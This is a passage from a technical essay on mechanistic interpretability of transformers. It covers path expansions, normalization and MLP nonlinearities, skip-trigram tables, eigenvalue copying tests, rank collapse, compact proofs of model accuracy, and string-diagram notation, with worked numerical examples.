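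Averaging over both orders gives each term 0.24. This average is the Shapley value, a convention for dividing credit, and nothing in the model makes it the correct one. Deleting terms gives yet another answer, since removing either term alone lowers the weight by only 0.10, while removing both lowers it by 0.48. The effects measured in two separate deletion tests would therefore add up to 0.20, less than half of the joint effect.

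Gradients understate the terms even more. At a weight of 0.98, a small increase in either term changes the weight by only about 0.018 per unit of score. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods could therefore give misleading results about induction heads. When such a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, the gradient on that position's key is small, which hides the role of the preceding token.

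The terms do add in the log odds, as contributions to a logit do. Each term of 2 multiplies the odds of the first source by 7.4, whichever is added first. But the OV circuit's output is multiplied by the attention weights, not the log odds, so this doesn't yield separate contributions to the logits. Work that traces attention back to features therefore decomposes the attention scores but not the attention weights.

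### Normalization: one divisor for the whole stream

Most of layer normalization fits into the expansion. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the learned scale and shift can be merged into neighboring weights. Dividing by the standard deviation does not fit, because the divisor depends on the whole residual stream vector at that position.

Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a reweighting of paths. Because the divisor is a single number, it can be moved past every matrix on a path, and it scales all paths through that normalization equally. But paths through different layers get different factors, which makes it hard to compare virtual heads from different parts of the model.

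The usual workaround is to freeze the normalization divisor at its value on one prompt. The contributions then add up exactly on that prompt, but a component's contribution can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to a two-dimensional stream and another writes (0, 4). For simplicity, let normalization divide by the vector's length, which is 5. The result is (0.6, 0.8). With the divisor frozen, the second component contributes nothing to the first coordinate. But deleting that component reduces the length to 3, which raises the first coordinate from 0.6 to 1.

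In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each head, they computed its contribution to the correct token's logit with the final divisor frozen. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, let the normalization recompute its divisor, and recorded how much the logit changed. The average gap between the two numbers was 49 percent of the average size of the real change, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 66 percent. The subtraction came after the last layer, so the final normalization alone caused the gap. Ranking GPT-2's 157 components by their share of the "Paris" logit therefore correctly splits up the logit on one prompt, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing.

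Normalization is easier to handle in the first attention layer. If the stream starts as just the token embedding, one can normalize every row of the embedding table in advance and then ignore that normalization, which is exact for every input. GPT-2 adds a position vector first, so one would have to normalize about 51 million combinations of token and position. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the keys of first-layer heads as a position part plus a content part. For the six heads it examines, the approximation typically moves 5 percent of the attention to different positions, which is a small enough error that the split can be useful.

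### GPT-2 without layer normalization

Baroni and colleagues also removed layer normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each divisor with a constant, the average spread when that normalization was removed, so the remaining operation is linear. Removing every normalization at once broke the models beyond repair, so they removed them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. They also added a training penalty that kept the spread similar across positions.

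Removing normalization raised the loss only slightly on most text. Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. On OpenWebText, the dataset used for the extra training, the loss was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than in control models that had the same amount of extra training but kept their normalization. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, it was 0.025 to 0.096 higher than in the original models, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 2.5 to 9 percent. Longer training did not eliminate the difference.

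In the largest model, GPT-2 XL, median loss on the unfiltered Pile rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, but mean loss jumped from 2.4 to 130 because the modified model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. The other modified sizes were also more confident than the originals. A few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer partly explain this. They affect all logits about equally, so they hardly change the ranking of tokens. They work through normalization, and they had no effect in the modified GPT-2 medium. A diagram that freezes the divisor would omit this mechanism for the same reason that it attributes nothing to the second component in the example above.

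In the modified models, the gap between a head's contribution and the effect of subtracting it fell to zero. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value with its value from another prompt, was no more accurate than before, which suggests that its error comes mainly from attention and the MLPs. Baroni and colleagues suggest using the modified models in place of the originals, but cautiously, because their internals are similar but not identical. For example, the residual stream vector at the first token is nearly ten times longer than at other positions in the original GPT-2 medium, but not in the modified one.

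### MLP layers: where a path cannot pass through

The simplest nonlinear function for an MLP's neurons is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses a smoothed version called GELU. Suppose two paths bring 3 and −2 to a neuron that uses ReLU. Applying ReLU to each number separately and adding the results would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3, but the neuron applies ReLU to their sum, which gives ReLU(1) = 1.

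The expansion still works on either side of the neuron. If $W_I$ is the matrix through which the MLP reads the stream, Elhage and colleagues show that in a one-layer transformer the neurons' inputs are

$$a_{\text{pre}} = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_I W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\big),$$

which is the formula for the logits with $W_I$ in place of $W_U$. The neurons' outputs then reach the logits through another fixed matrix. Paths therefore run from tokens to neurons and from neurons to logits, and the difficulty is confined to the neurons themselves. In a deeper model, though, a route may pass through neurons in many layers, and the neurons are hard to interpret one by one. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes transcoders, which map features in one layer to features in the next, as circumventing MLPs altogether.

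An MLP generally can't be expanded into paths the way an attention head can, because it is nonlinear. With $a$ for the attention layer and $m$ for the MLP, a block is $(1+m)(1+a)$, where a product means applying the left function to the output of the right one. Multiplying this out into four paths, $1 + a + m + ma$, replaces the MLP's actual output, $m(x + a(x))$, with $m(x) + m(a(x))$. In general the two are equal only if $m$ is linear. For example, if $x = 3$, $a(x) = -2$ and the MLP is a ReLU, the four paths add up to 3 − 2 + 3 + 0 = 4, while the block produces 1 + 1 = 2.

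In a model with MLPs, the stream is still a running total, and the model can still be drawn as a tree with a separate copy of a component for every path that reaches it. The output is not the sum of those paths, however, because an MLP's output depends nonlinearly on all its inputs together. An attention layer is also nonlinear, so the naive expansion would fail for an attention-only model too. Path expansion avoids this by using attention patterns computed from the full stream in every term and splitting only the vectors that the head moves by path.

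### Freezing neurons as well

The same method works for neurons. We can write ReLU$(z)$ as $g \cdot z$, where the gate $g$ is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, $z$ is 1, so we freeze the gate at 1 and the two paths contribute 3 and −2, which add up to the neuron's output of 1. If the paths had supplied 2 and −3, $z$ would be −1, the gate would be 0, and both paths would contribute nothing. The contributions always add up to the neuron's output, but they leave out each path's effect on the gate, just as frozen attention leaves out Q- and K-composition.

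*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of freezing to two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For a given input, the frozen model is a set of matrices that reproduces the output vector to within about one part in a million. The ordinary matrix of derivatives does not reproduce the output, just as multiplying the slope of $x^2$ at 3 by 3 gives 18 instead of 9. The frozen matrices are exact only for that input, up to the error above, so another prompt needs a new set.

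Llama, Qwen and Gemma models have gated MLPs, which multiply the output of one linear map (the content) by the output of a second linear map passed through a nonlinear function (the gate). *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes a method that first freezes the gate to trace where the content came from, then freezes the content to trace what set the gate. This recovers some of what freezing only one leaves out. But each trace divides up the same product, so adding the two sets of credits would count the neuron's output twice.

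### Expanding derivatives

Derivatives always have a path expansion, whatever the nonlinear steps, because the chain rule turns a composition of functions into a product of matrices. Let $A$ and $M$ now stand for the matrices of derivatives of the attention layer and the MLP at one particular input. The derivative of the whole block is

$$(I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA,$$

and this time the four paths are legitimate. The sum describes how the output responds to a very small change in the block's input.

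The derivative of an attention layer is also the sum of its heads' derivatives. Each head's derivative has one part for changes in the content the head moves and one for changes in its attention weights. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) extends a split of this kind to blocks with normalization. Normalization can rotate a small change as well as rescale it before it reaches the attention layer, whereas a frozen divisor can only rescale it. For example, if we lengthen the stream vector (3, 4) without changing its direction, its normalized version stays the same. The derivative correctly gives zero change, but freezing the divisor gives an increase.

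*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses the four-path split to study how input changes affect the output of vision and language models. In a convolutional image classifier, which has analogous paths, the path contributions added up to the full derivative to within about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the derivative predicts the effect of a larger change.

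Shu tested that separately. In a vision transformer, he selected units that, according to the derivatives, counteracted the effect of changing an image's background. He then weakened their response to the change by 10 percent on images he had not used to select them. As predicted, the effect of the background change grew, but only by 0.0002 to 0.0004 logits. The test supports the direction of the prediction for small interventions, but it doesn't show how well the prediction would hold if the units were removed entirely.

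How the contributions are grouped also affects whether they appear to reinforce or cancel each other. If ten units contribute +1 each and five contribute −1 each, the total of 5 is larger than expected if the signs were random, so the units reinforce each other on balance. Grouped by sign, the same contributions become +10 and −5, which looks like cancellation. In the image classifier, Shu found that single channels reinforced each other while groups cancelled on 248 of 444 images. A diagram with one arrow per unit can therefore show reinforcement where a diagram with one arrow per group shows cancellation, even if both have the correct total.

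### Jet expansions: paths plus a remainder

Jet expansion, the method of Chen and colleagues, repairs the faulty four-path formula by adding a correction called the remainder. A jet is a Taylor series cut off after a chosen number of terms, called its order, and treated as a function. When a nonlinear layer receives a sum of inputs, the method uses a jet to approximate the layer around each input, then takes a weighted average of the results, with weights that add up to one. The remainder is the difference between the layer's actual output and this average.

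We can apply this to the neuron that receives 3 and −2, whose output is ReLU(1) = 1. (The theory assumes smooth functions, and ReLU is not smooth at zero, but that makes no difference here.) At order zero, equal weights give half of ReLU(3) plus half of ReLU(−2), or 1.5, so the remainder is −0.5. At order one, the tangent lines at 3 and −2, evaluated at the total input of 1, give 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so the remainder is +0.5. Putting all the weight on the first tangent leaves no remainder. The paths thus depend on the order and on the weights, and we can adjust the weights for each prompt to make the remainder small.

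The paths and the remainder sum exactly to the model on every input because the remainder is defined as the difference between the model and the paths. This equality is informative only if the remainder is small, and Chen and colleagues note that the remainder is not guaranteed to shrink as the order grows. They treat its size as an empirical question and describe the method as a way to rewrite a model rather than strictly approximate it.

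Their evidence is encouraging but limited. Over 100 example sentences, the logits from their expansions of several GPT models had cosine similarities close to 1 with the models' own logits. But cosine similarity ignores the size of the logits, and these expansions had at most one term per block, not the full set of $2^L$ paths. They also used short paths to guess the roles of attention heads in the first layer of OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data, and then removed those heads. The relevant logits fell in every case, by 0.157 for a head associated with mathematical notation but by only 0.0001 for one associated with phrases such as "into account". They suggest that other components may do the same job, and that they had examined only some of the paths.

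### Bilinear MLPs: layers that multiply out

Another option is to build the MLP so that it has an exact expansion. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a layer that Sharkey had proposed for this purpose in 2023. It is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function on the gate:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron is a product of two linear functions, so the distributive law applies to both. If two paths bring 3 and −2 to the first factor and 1 and 2 to the second, the neuron's output is (3 − 2)(1 + 2) = 3, and it splits into 3 + 6 − 2 − 4. This is an identity for every input. It has the same form as the expansion of an attention score, with one term for every pair of paths, so the credit belongs to pairs and not to single paths.

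For any direction in the layer's output, the weights combine into one matrix $Q$, and the output in that direction is $x^{\top} Q x$. Only the symmetric part of $Q$ matters, since the rest cancels when the same $x$ stands on both sides. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which gives

$$x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i^{\top} x)^2 .$$

This form has no pair terms, and one can rank the remaining terms by eigenvalue without running the model. In small classifiers of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues kept only a few eigenvectors for each digit and lost about 0.01 percent in accuracy. They also found a small circuit in a language model that reverses the sentiment of the predicted word after "not". That analysis started from features that an auxiliary model had learned from activations, so it did not rely on weights alone.

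Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform better than ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU, the gated design that many current models use. Compared with SwiGLU, bilinear layers had equal loss for the same training time and marginally higher loss for the same amount of data.

But the expansion grows quickly with depth. One bilinear layer multiplies entries of its input in pairs, the next multiplies pairs of those products, and after twelve layers a single term can contain 4,096 factors. Attention patterns and normalization still need separate treatment. The method also requires bilinear layers, and most current models use SwiGLU, which applies a nonlinear function to its gate, so their MLPs can't be expanded this way.

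## Exact but too large to read: weight tables, summaries and proofs

One-layer attention-only models have no MLPs, so their path expansion is exact on every prompt if we leave normalization aside. An exact description isn't enough to understand a model. The raw weights are also exact, and nobody understands a model just by having its weights, so if the expansion helps, it must be because of its form.

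The expansion does help in one way, because the entries of its tables refer to tokens rather than unlabeled coordinates. But the tables are very large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each OV table has 2.5 billion entries, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and each QK table is just as large. Reading a single table at one entry per second would take about 79 years. Twelve heads and the direct path make 25 tables, with 62.5 billion entries in total. If the model is as wide as GPT-2, it has about 79 million weights, so the expansion has almost 800 times as many entries as the model has weights.

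Elhage and colleagues compare the expanded model to a Chinese room. In John Searle's thought experiment of that name, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. A person could likewise compute the right logits by following the tables, without learning anything general about the model.

Elhage and colleagues also ask whether they "fully understand" their one-layer models, and answer that it depends on what the phrase means. They understand the models as one might understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database from knowing what a query does. No mystery remains about the algorithm, but there is far too much content to keep in mind. This seems right. One can look up what "France" does to "Paris" through the seventh head, but to say what that head does in general, one has to search its table or summarize it.

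### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for the skip-trigrams with the largest entries. In "keep … in mind", for example, "keep" is the source token, "in" the current token and "mind" a possible next token.

Most heads in these models use much of their capacity for copying. They attend to a source token mainly from places where it could plausibly come next, and raise that token's logit. Some heads handle words that the model splits into tokens differently depending on whether a space precedes them. For example, "Ralph" is one token with a preceding space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without it. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". Other entries make sense only with outside knowledge. After "Israel … K", one head raises the logit of "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

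The tables also reveal mistakes that the model is bound to make. For a given source token, a head's contribution is an attention weight, which depends on the current token, times an OV entry, which depends on the next token. Suppose a head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and the OV entries of "keep" for "mind" and "bay" are both 4. The head then adds 2 to the logit in all four cases:

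| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2 | 2 |
| at | 2 | 2 |

A single head that raises the correct phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Attention weights are never negative, so to raise both correct phrases, both weights and both OV entries must be positive, which makes all four products positive. A second head could separate the phrases. The direct path could also lower "mind" after "at", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came earlier.

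Elhage and colleagues saw many such bugs in the expanded weights, though they chose their published examples partly for interest and didn't measure how much the bugs reduced the model's accuracy. The expansion is useful here because it lets readers predict specific errors and explain why they occur. But readers also need to know English to tell which combinations in the tables are errors.

### Tokens compete for attention

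Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. A small example shows that this is false if it means that each skip-trigram adds a fixed amount to a logit whenever its tokens occur.

Suppose every text consists of A or B, then C or D, then Q. The next token is T after ACQ and BDQ, and F after ADQ and BCQ. With fixed contributions, the lead of T over F is a sum $f + g + c$, where $f$ depends on the first token, $g$ on the second, and $c$ covers everything that stays the same. The lead has to be positive for AC and BD, so

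$$f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D) + 2c > 0.$$

The lead has to be negative for AD and BC, but those two leads add up to the same expression, which would then have to be negative, so no set of skip-trigrams can solve this task.

A one-layer model with two heads can give T a positive lead for ACQ and BDQ and a negative lead for ADQ and BCQ. At Q, the first head scores B at 10, C and D at 5, and everything else at 0. If B is present, it gets more than 99 percent of the attention, and the head writes nothing for it. If A is present instead, nearly all the attention goes to C or D, and the head adds about 1 to T's lead for C or subtracts about 1 for D. The second head scores A at 10 instead of B, and it subtracts for C and adds for D. Together, the heads give T a lead of about +0.98 for the first two texts and −0.98 for the other two.

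In this model, the rows for A and B in the OV tables are zero, so these tokens add nothing directly to any logit, and a search for large OV entries would miss them. They still determine whether C favors T or F, by drawing attention away from other tokens.

The expansion is still exact, since each head's term contains the attention pattern after the softmax. But a table entry can't be read as a separate rule, because an attention weight depends on all the source tokens, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They also warn that QK entries are not comparable between different current tokens. If one current token has an entry of 20 for every source token, and another has 5 for one source token and 0 for the rest, the first has the larger entries but spreads its attention evenly.

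Skip-trigrams can still be a useful description if one remembers that they compete for attention. The error from reading each one on its own depends on which tokens tend to occur together, and the weights don't contain that information. For example, a head might attend strongly to programming keywords and write nothing for them, which would switch off its other skip-trigrams in computer code. Someone who read only the OV table would expect those skip-trigrams to work everywhere.

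### Summarizing a table by its eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues looked for a number they could use to tell whether a head copies, instead of reading its table. Let $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ be the head's OV circuit. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the combination raises its own logits. For example, such an eigenvector might contrast plural words with singular words, so that, roughly, each group raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other group.

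This summary also takes little compute. $M$ is the product of $W_U W_O$ and $W_V W_E$, and the inner dimension of that product is the head dimension, 64. Multiplying them in the opposite order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues, so at most 64 numbers summarize the 2.5 billion entries of $M$.

A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, along with many complex ones. In the trained one-layer model, positive eigenvalues dominated so clearly that Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads as significantly copying. They reached the same conclusion by inspecting the tables.

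Still, the test can mislead. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and yet make some tokens lower their own logits. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so it passes as a copying matrix. But the first column gives the effect of the first token, which lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 4. The eigenvectors are $(1,-1)$ for eigenvalue 1 and $(1,-2)$ for eigenvalue 3, and they point in nearly the same direction. To write the first token in terms of them, we need a negative amount of the second:

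$$(1,0) = 2\,(1,-1) - (1,-2).$$

$M$ leaves the first part unchanged and triples the second, which gives $(2,-2) - (3,-6) = (-1,4)$. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, as they are for a symmetric matrix, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that every token raised its own logit.

A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here holds each token's effect on itself. In this example, both sums are 4. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying on average, but some tokens may not be copied. Elhage and colleagues also checked the diagonals and found that they leaned strongly positive, so the pathological case probably doesn't explain their result.

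Deciding what to count as copying is harder. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that help the model choose pronouns and verb forms by copying a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens.

### Rank collapse: a theorem about all the paths

A proof can use an expansion that is too large to read. Dong and colleagues used theirs to show that attention without the bypass makes all positions alike. They measure how much the positions differ by subtracting from each one the single vector that best fits them all, then taking the size of what is left, $r$. When all positions hold the same vector, $r$ is zero and the stream, written as a matrix, has rank at most one, so they call the effect rank collapse.

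For a network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and no bypass, they prove

$$r_L \;\le\; c^{\,(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $r_0$ is the difference between positions at the start, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $\beta$ is a limit on the size of the heads' weights. The bound shrinks with depth whenever $\sqrt{c}\, r_0$ is below 1. If $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, it falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three.

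The exponent of 3 comes from the way attention scores split. If we write the vector at each position as a shared part plus a difference, the score between two positions has four terms. The two that don't depend on the source position cancel in the softmax. The term that combines the shared query with the source's difference makes every position attend in the same way. Only the term with a difference in both the query and the key can make positions attend differently, and it matters only if the values differ too. The difference left after a layer is therefore roughly a product of three differences, which is far smaller than any one of them when all are small.

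The path decomposition extends this from one head to many, because each of the $H^L$ paths is a network with a single head per layer. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but each path collapses much faster than that, so their sum collapses too.

No such theorem can hold once the bypass is restored, because if the heads write nothing, the direct path carries the input through unchanged and the positions stay as different as they were. Dong and colleagues derive an upper bound for this case, but it is too large to be informative, and they leave a tight lower bound as an open problem. The theorem applies to networks without the bypass, which nobody deploys, but it helps explain why the bypass is necessary.

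They also tested paths of different lengths in small trained transformers with the bypass. For each length, they kept only the outputs of a random sample of paths and measured how well the sum of those outputs solved the task. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorizing labels, 0.6 on sorting letters and 0.65 on finding the outer points of a set. Long paths did little better than guessing. This supports the idea that short paths contribute most of the model's performance, but the models had only six layers of two or three heads, and the test can't detect long paths that are useless alone but matter as corrections to short ones.

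### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove results about particular trained models rather than a whole class of networks. They ask how much a person's understanding of a model can shorten a proof that the model works.

They chose the very simple task of outputting the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their models have one attention layer with one head, a 32-dimensional stream, and no MLP or normalization. They trained 151 such models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

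In the expansion of each model, the QK scores depend almost entirely on the size of the source number, and raising that number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The OV circuit mostly copies, and the direct path and position terms contribute very little. The explanation is therefore that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

This is only approximately true. If the other three numbers are each 1 smaller than the largest, the largest gets only about 53 percent of the attention. For roughly the seven smallest numbers, the OV circuit raises another number's logit more than the number's own. But all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of sequences, so the exception hardly affects accuracy.

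Each proof consists of a program that takes the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the model, the program assumes that part takes the values that would hurt accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace a part with zero or an average and observe the effect.

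The simplest proof, brute force, runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives an exact result and requires no understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues measure what a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behavior. For brute force, this count is about a billion, one for each of 64 logits on each sequence.

The next proof uses the expansion and checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues can prove that the model is right on a sequence whenever it is right on all the related simple sequences. They call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

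Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of a still shorter kind of proof, which they call sub-cubic. These proofs rely on the explanation itself. For instance, they group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. The table gives averages over the 151 models for some of the proofs.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained numbers | Guaranteed accuracy |
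|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Simplified QK circuit, error bounded cheaply | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The benefit of path expansion is clearest in the cubic proof. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with input length. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3, whereas the cubic proof guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy in under two minutes.

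In the sub-cubic proof, the step called "separating averages" alone doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. Suppose one term is −10 or +10 depending on a number $y$, and a second term is +10 or −10 for the same $y$, plus or minus 1 due to other factors. Their sum never falls below −1. If the program finds the worst case of each term separately, it gets −10 and −11, which add up to −21, because it uses a different $y$ for each. Moving the second term's average for each $y$ into the first term before finding the worst cases gives the correct −1.

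### Short proofs give weaker guarantees

Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding of the model give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A shorter proof replaces more of the model with a simplified version, which loses accuracy unless the model fits it perfectly. But among proofs of the same kind, better explanations give stronger guarantees. Several proofs treat the QK table as if it depended only on the size of the source number, and their bounds are tighter for models where this is closer to true. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to this simple form accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the bound between models.

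Proofs are therefore an attractive way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as a general test that can score the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation from any other method. An explanation that sounds plausible but misses part of the mechanism will produce a loose bound or a long proof. But a loose bound can also mean that nobody has found the right way to use a good explanation, as the effect of separating averages shows.

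The proofs also leave part of these tiny models unsummarized. Gross and colleagues could not bound the OV circuit efficiently without multiplying it out in full, though they could describe it in one word, "copying". They add that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the models.

### Small errors that a proof cannot ignore

The hardest problem Gross and colleagues found was bounding the combined effect of errors with no known pattern. The QK table is a product of four matrices, and a rank-one table, in which every row is a multiple of a single row, approximates it very well. To save more operations, they approximated each matrix separately and bounded the errors, which were small. But because they didn't know how the errors combine, they had to assume that the errors reinforce each other as much as possible. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger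 than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed a useful accuracy.

The gap between the typical sum and the worst-case sum grows quickly with the number of terms. If 10,000 terms each contribute +0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum is typically around 1 in size. If we know only that each term is at most 0.01 in size, we have to allow for a sum as large as 100.

An expansion with trillions of paths is prone to this difficulty. A researcher may be right to drop the small paths from a diagram because they nearly cancel, but be unable to prove that they do without computing their sum. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such noise doesn't build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the guarantee.

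### Guarantees for parts of larger models

Later work has tried to automate these proofs and to apply them to larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's activations in many layers with one set of features. A person no longer has to write a new proof for every model, because a general procedure turns the crosscoder into a proof. The procedure bounds the error layer by layer. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the error before layer $l$ and $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, then

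$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{the new error made in layer } l .$$

If each layer can stretch an error by a factor of 3, an error in the first layer could grow by a factor of $3^{12}$, or about 530,000, over the next twelve. The resulting bounds were vacuous (they guaranteed nothing useful) for the full model, but not within a single MLP layer.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features that act on the same neuron. In the second layer of a small model that writes children's stories, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10 percent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered. A crosscoder trained with a penalty on these interactions preserved 63 percent. The error term is therefore already useful as a training target, although the proof has not yet worked on a whole language model.

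In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify a narrower claim about how far an interpretable substitute for one layer can stray from what the model computes there. They take a sentence, allow some words to change to synonyms, and build a continuous region of stream vectors around the resulting variants. A verifier then computes an upper limit on the substitute's error across that region. In GPT-2, this limit grew in later layers. The errors that deliberate attacks could produce grew too, so weakness in the verifier doesn't fully explain the increase.

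When they retrained one substitute with the verifier's bound in the objective, the certified error fell by about 90 percent. They could still guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20. They attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases when one word is replaced with a synonym. Their verifier can't yet follow a region through the whole model, so they build a new region at each layer from observed vectors. The certificates therefore don't combine into a guarantee for the whole model.

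Similar methods can certify a circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a network and its proposed circuit into one network with a shared input, then use a verifier to check that the two outputs stay close over a continuous region of inputs. In their tests on image models, circuits certified this way were much more robust to small input changes than circuits chosen from sampled inputs.

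Hadad and colleagues also give an example in which two circuits with no components in common both match a network exactly, so exact agreement does not determine the mechanism. A toy network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six components by exclusive or, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first component computes $x_2$, the second and third compute $x_1$, the fourth and fifth compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. The first component alone reproduces this output on every input. The second and fourth together also reproduce it, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, though neither does alone.

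## What a circuit diagram can keep and what it drops

One might rank the algebra above the pictures with an argument like this:

1. Path expansion is exact.
2. Circuit diagrams leave things out.
3. An account that leaves things out is less rigorous than one that doesn't.
4. So circuit diagrams are less rigorous than path expansion.

Path expansion is exact under the conditions described earlier, but only if the sum includes every term. Leaving the virtual head out of the two-position model's sum gives 3.25 instead of 0.5, with or without a diagram.

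Drawing a computation as a diagram need not lose any information, but choosing only a few of its terms does, whether we write them as a formula or draw them as arrows. Whether a circuit diagram leaves anything out therefore depends on the kind of diagram, and people use the word for at least three kinds: an exact notation, in which each picture is an equation; a selected subgraph, which keeps some of a model's connections; and a schematic, which merges components into labeled groups.

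### Pictures that are equations

Roger Penrose introduced a graphical notation for arrays of numbers in 1971. In the version Taylor uses, an array is a shape with one line for each index, so a vector has one line and a matrix has two. Joining two lines means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Two matrices joined end to end therefore represent their product, whose entries are $\sum_k M_{ik} N_{kj}$.

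The residual stream has one index for positions and one for the entries of each vector, so it needs two lines. Attention patterns act on the position line and weight matrices on the vector line. With frozen attention, the expansion of a two-layer model contains three types of term, which look like this from left to right:

```
Direct path
  position  ──────────────────────────────────────
  vector    ──[W_E]────────────────────────[W_U]──

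Through head a
  position  ─────────[ A^a  ]─────────────────────
  vector    ──[W_E]──[W_OV^a]──────────────[W_U]──

Through head a, then head b
  position  ─────────[ A^a  ]──[ A^b  ]───────────
  vector    ──[W_E]──[W_OV^a]──[W_OV^b]────[W_U]──
```

The model is the sum of all such pictures, and there are 169 of them with twelve heads per layer. No box touches both lines, so we can slide the boxes on one line without affecting the other. The rule behind path expansion, $(A_2 \otimes W_2)(A_1 \otimes W_1) = (A_2 A_1) \otimes (W_2 W_1)$, needs no separate proof in this notation because both sides are drawn as the same picture.

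Mathematicians call such pictures string diagrams. *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories* (Selinger, 2009) collects theorems that justify reasoning with them. Roughly, an equation follows from the basic rules of composition if and only if one can deform the diagram of one side into the diagram of the other without changing its connections. *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (2016) therefore describes such diagrams as capable of providing "bona-fide proofs". The theorems cover only equations that hold whatever numbers are in the boxes. If training made $W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a$ zero, the third picture would represent zero but look the same.

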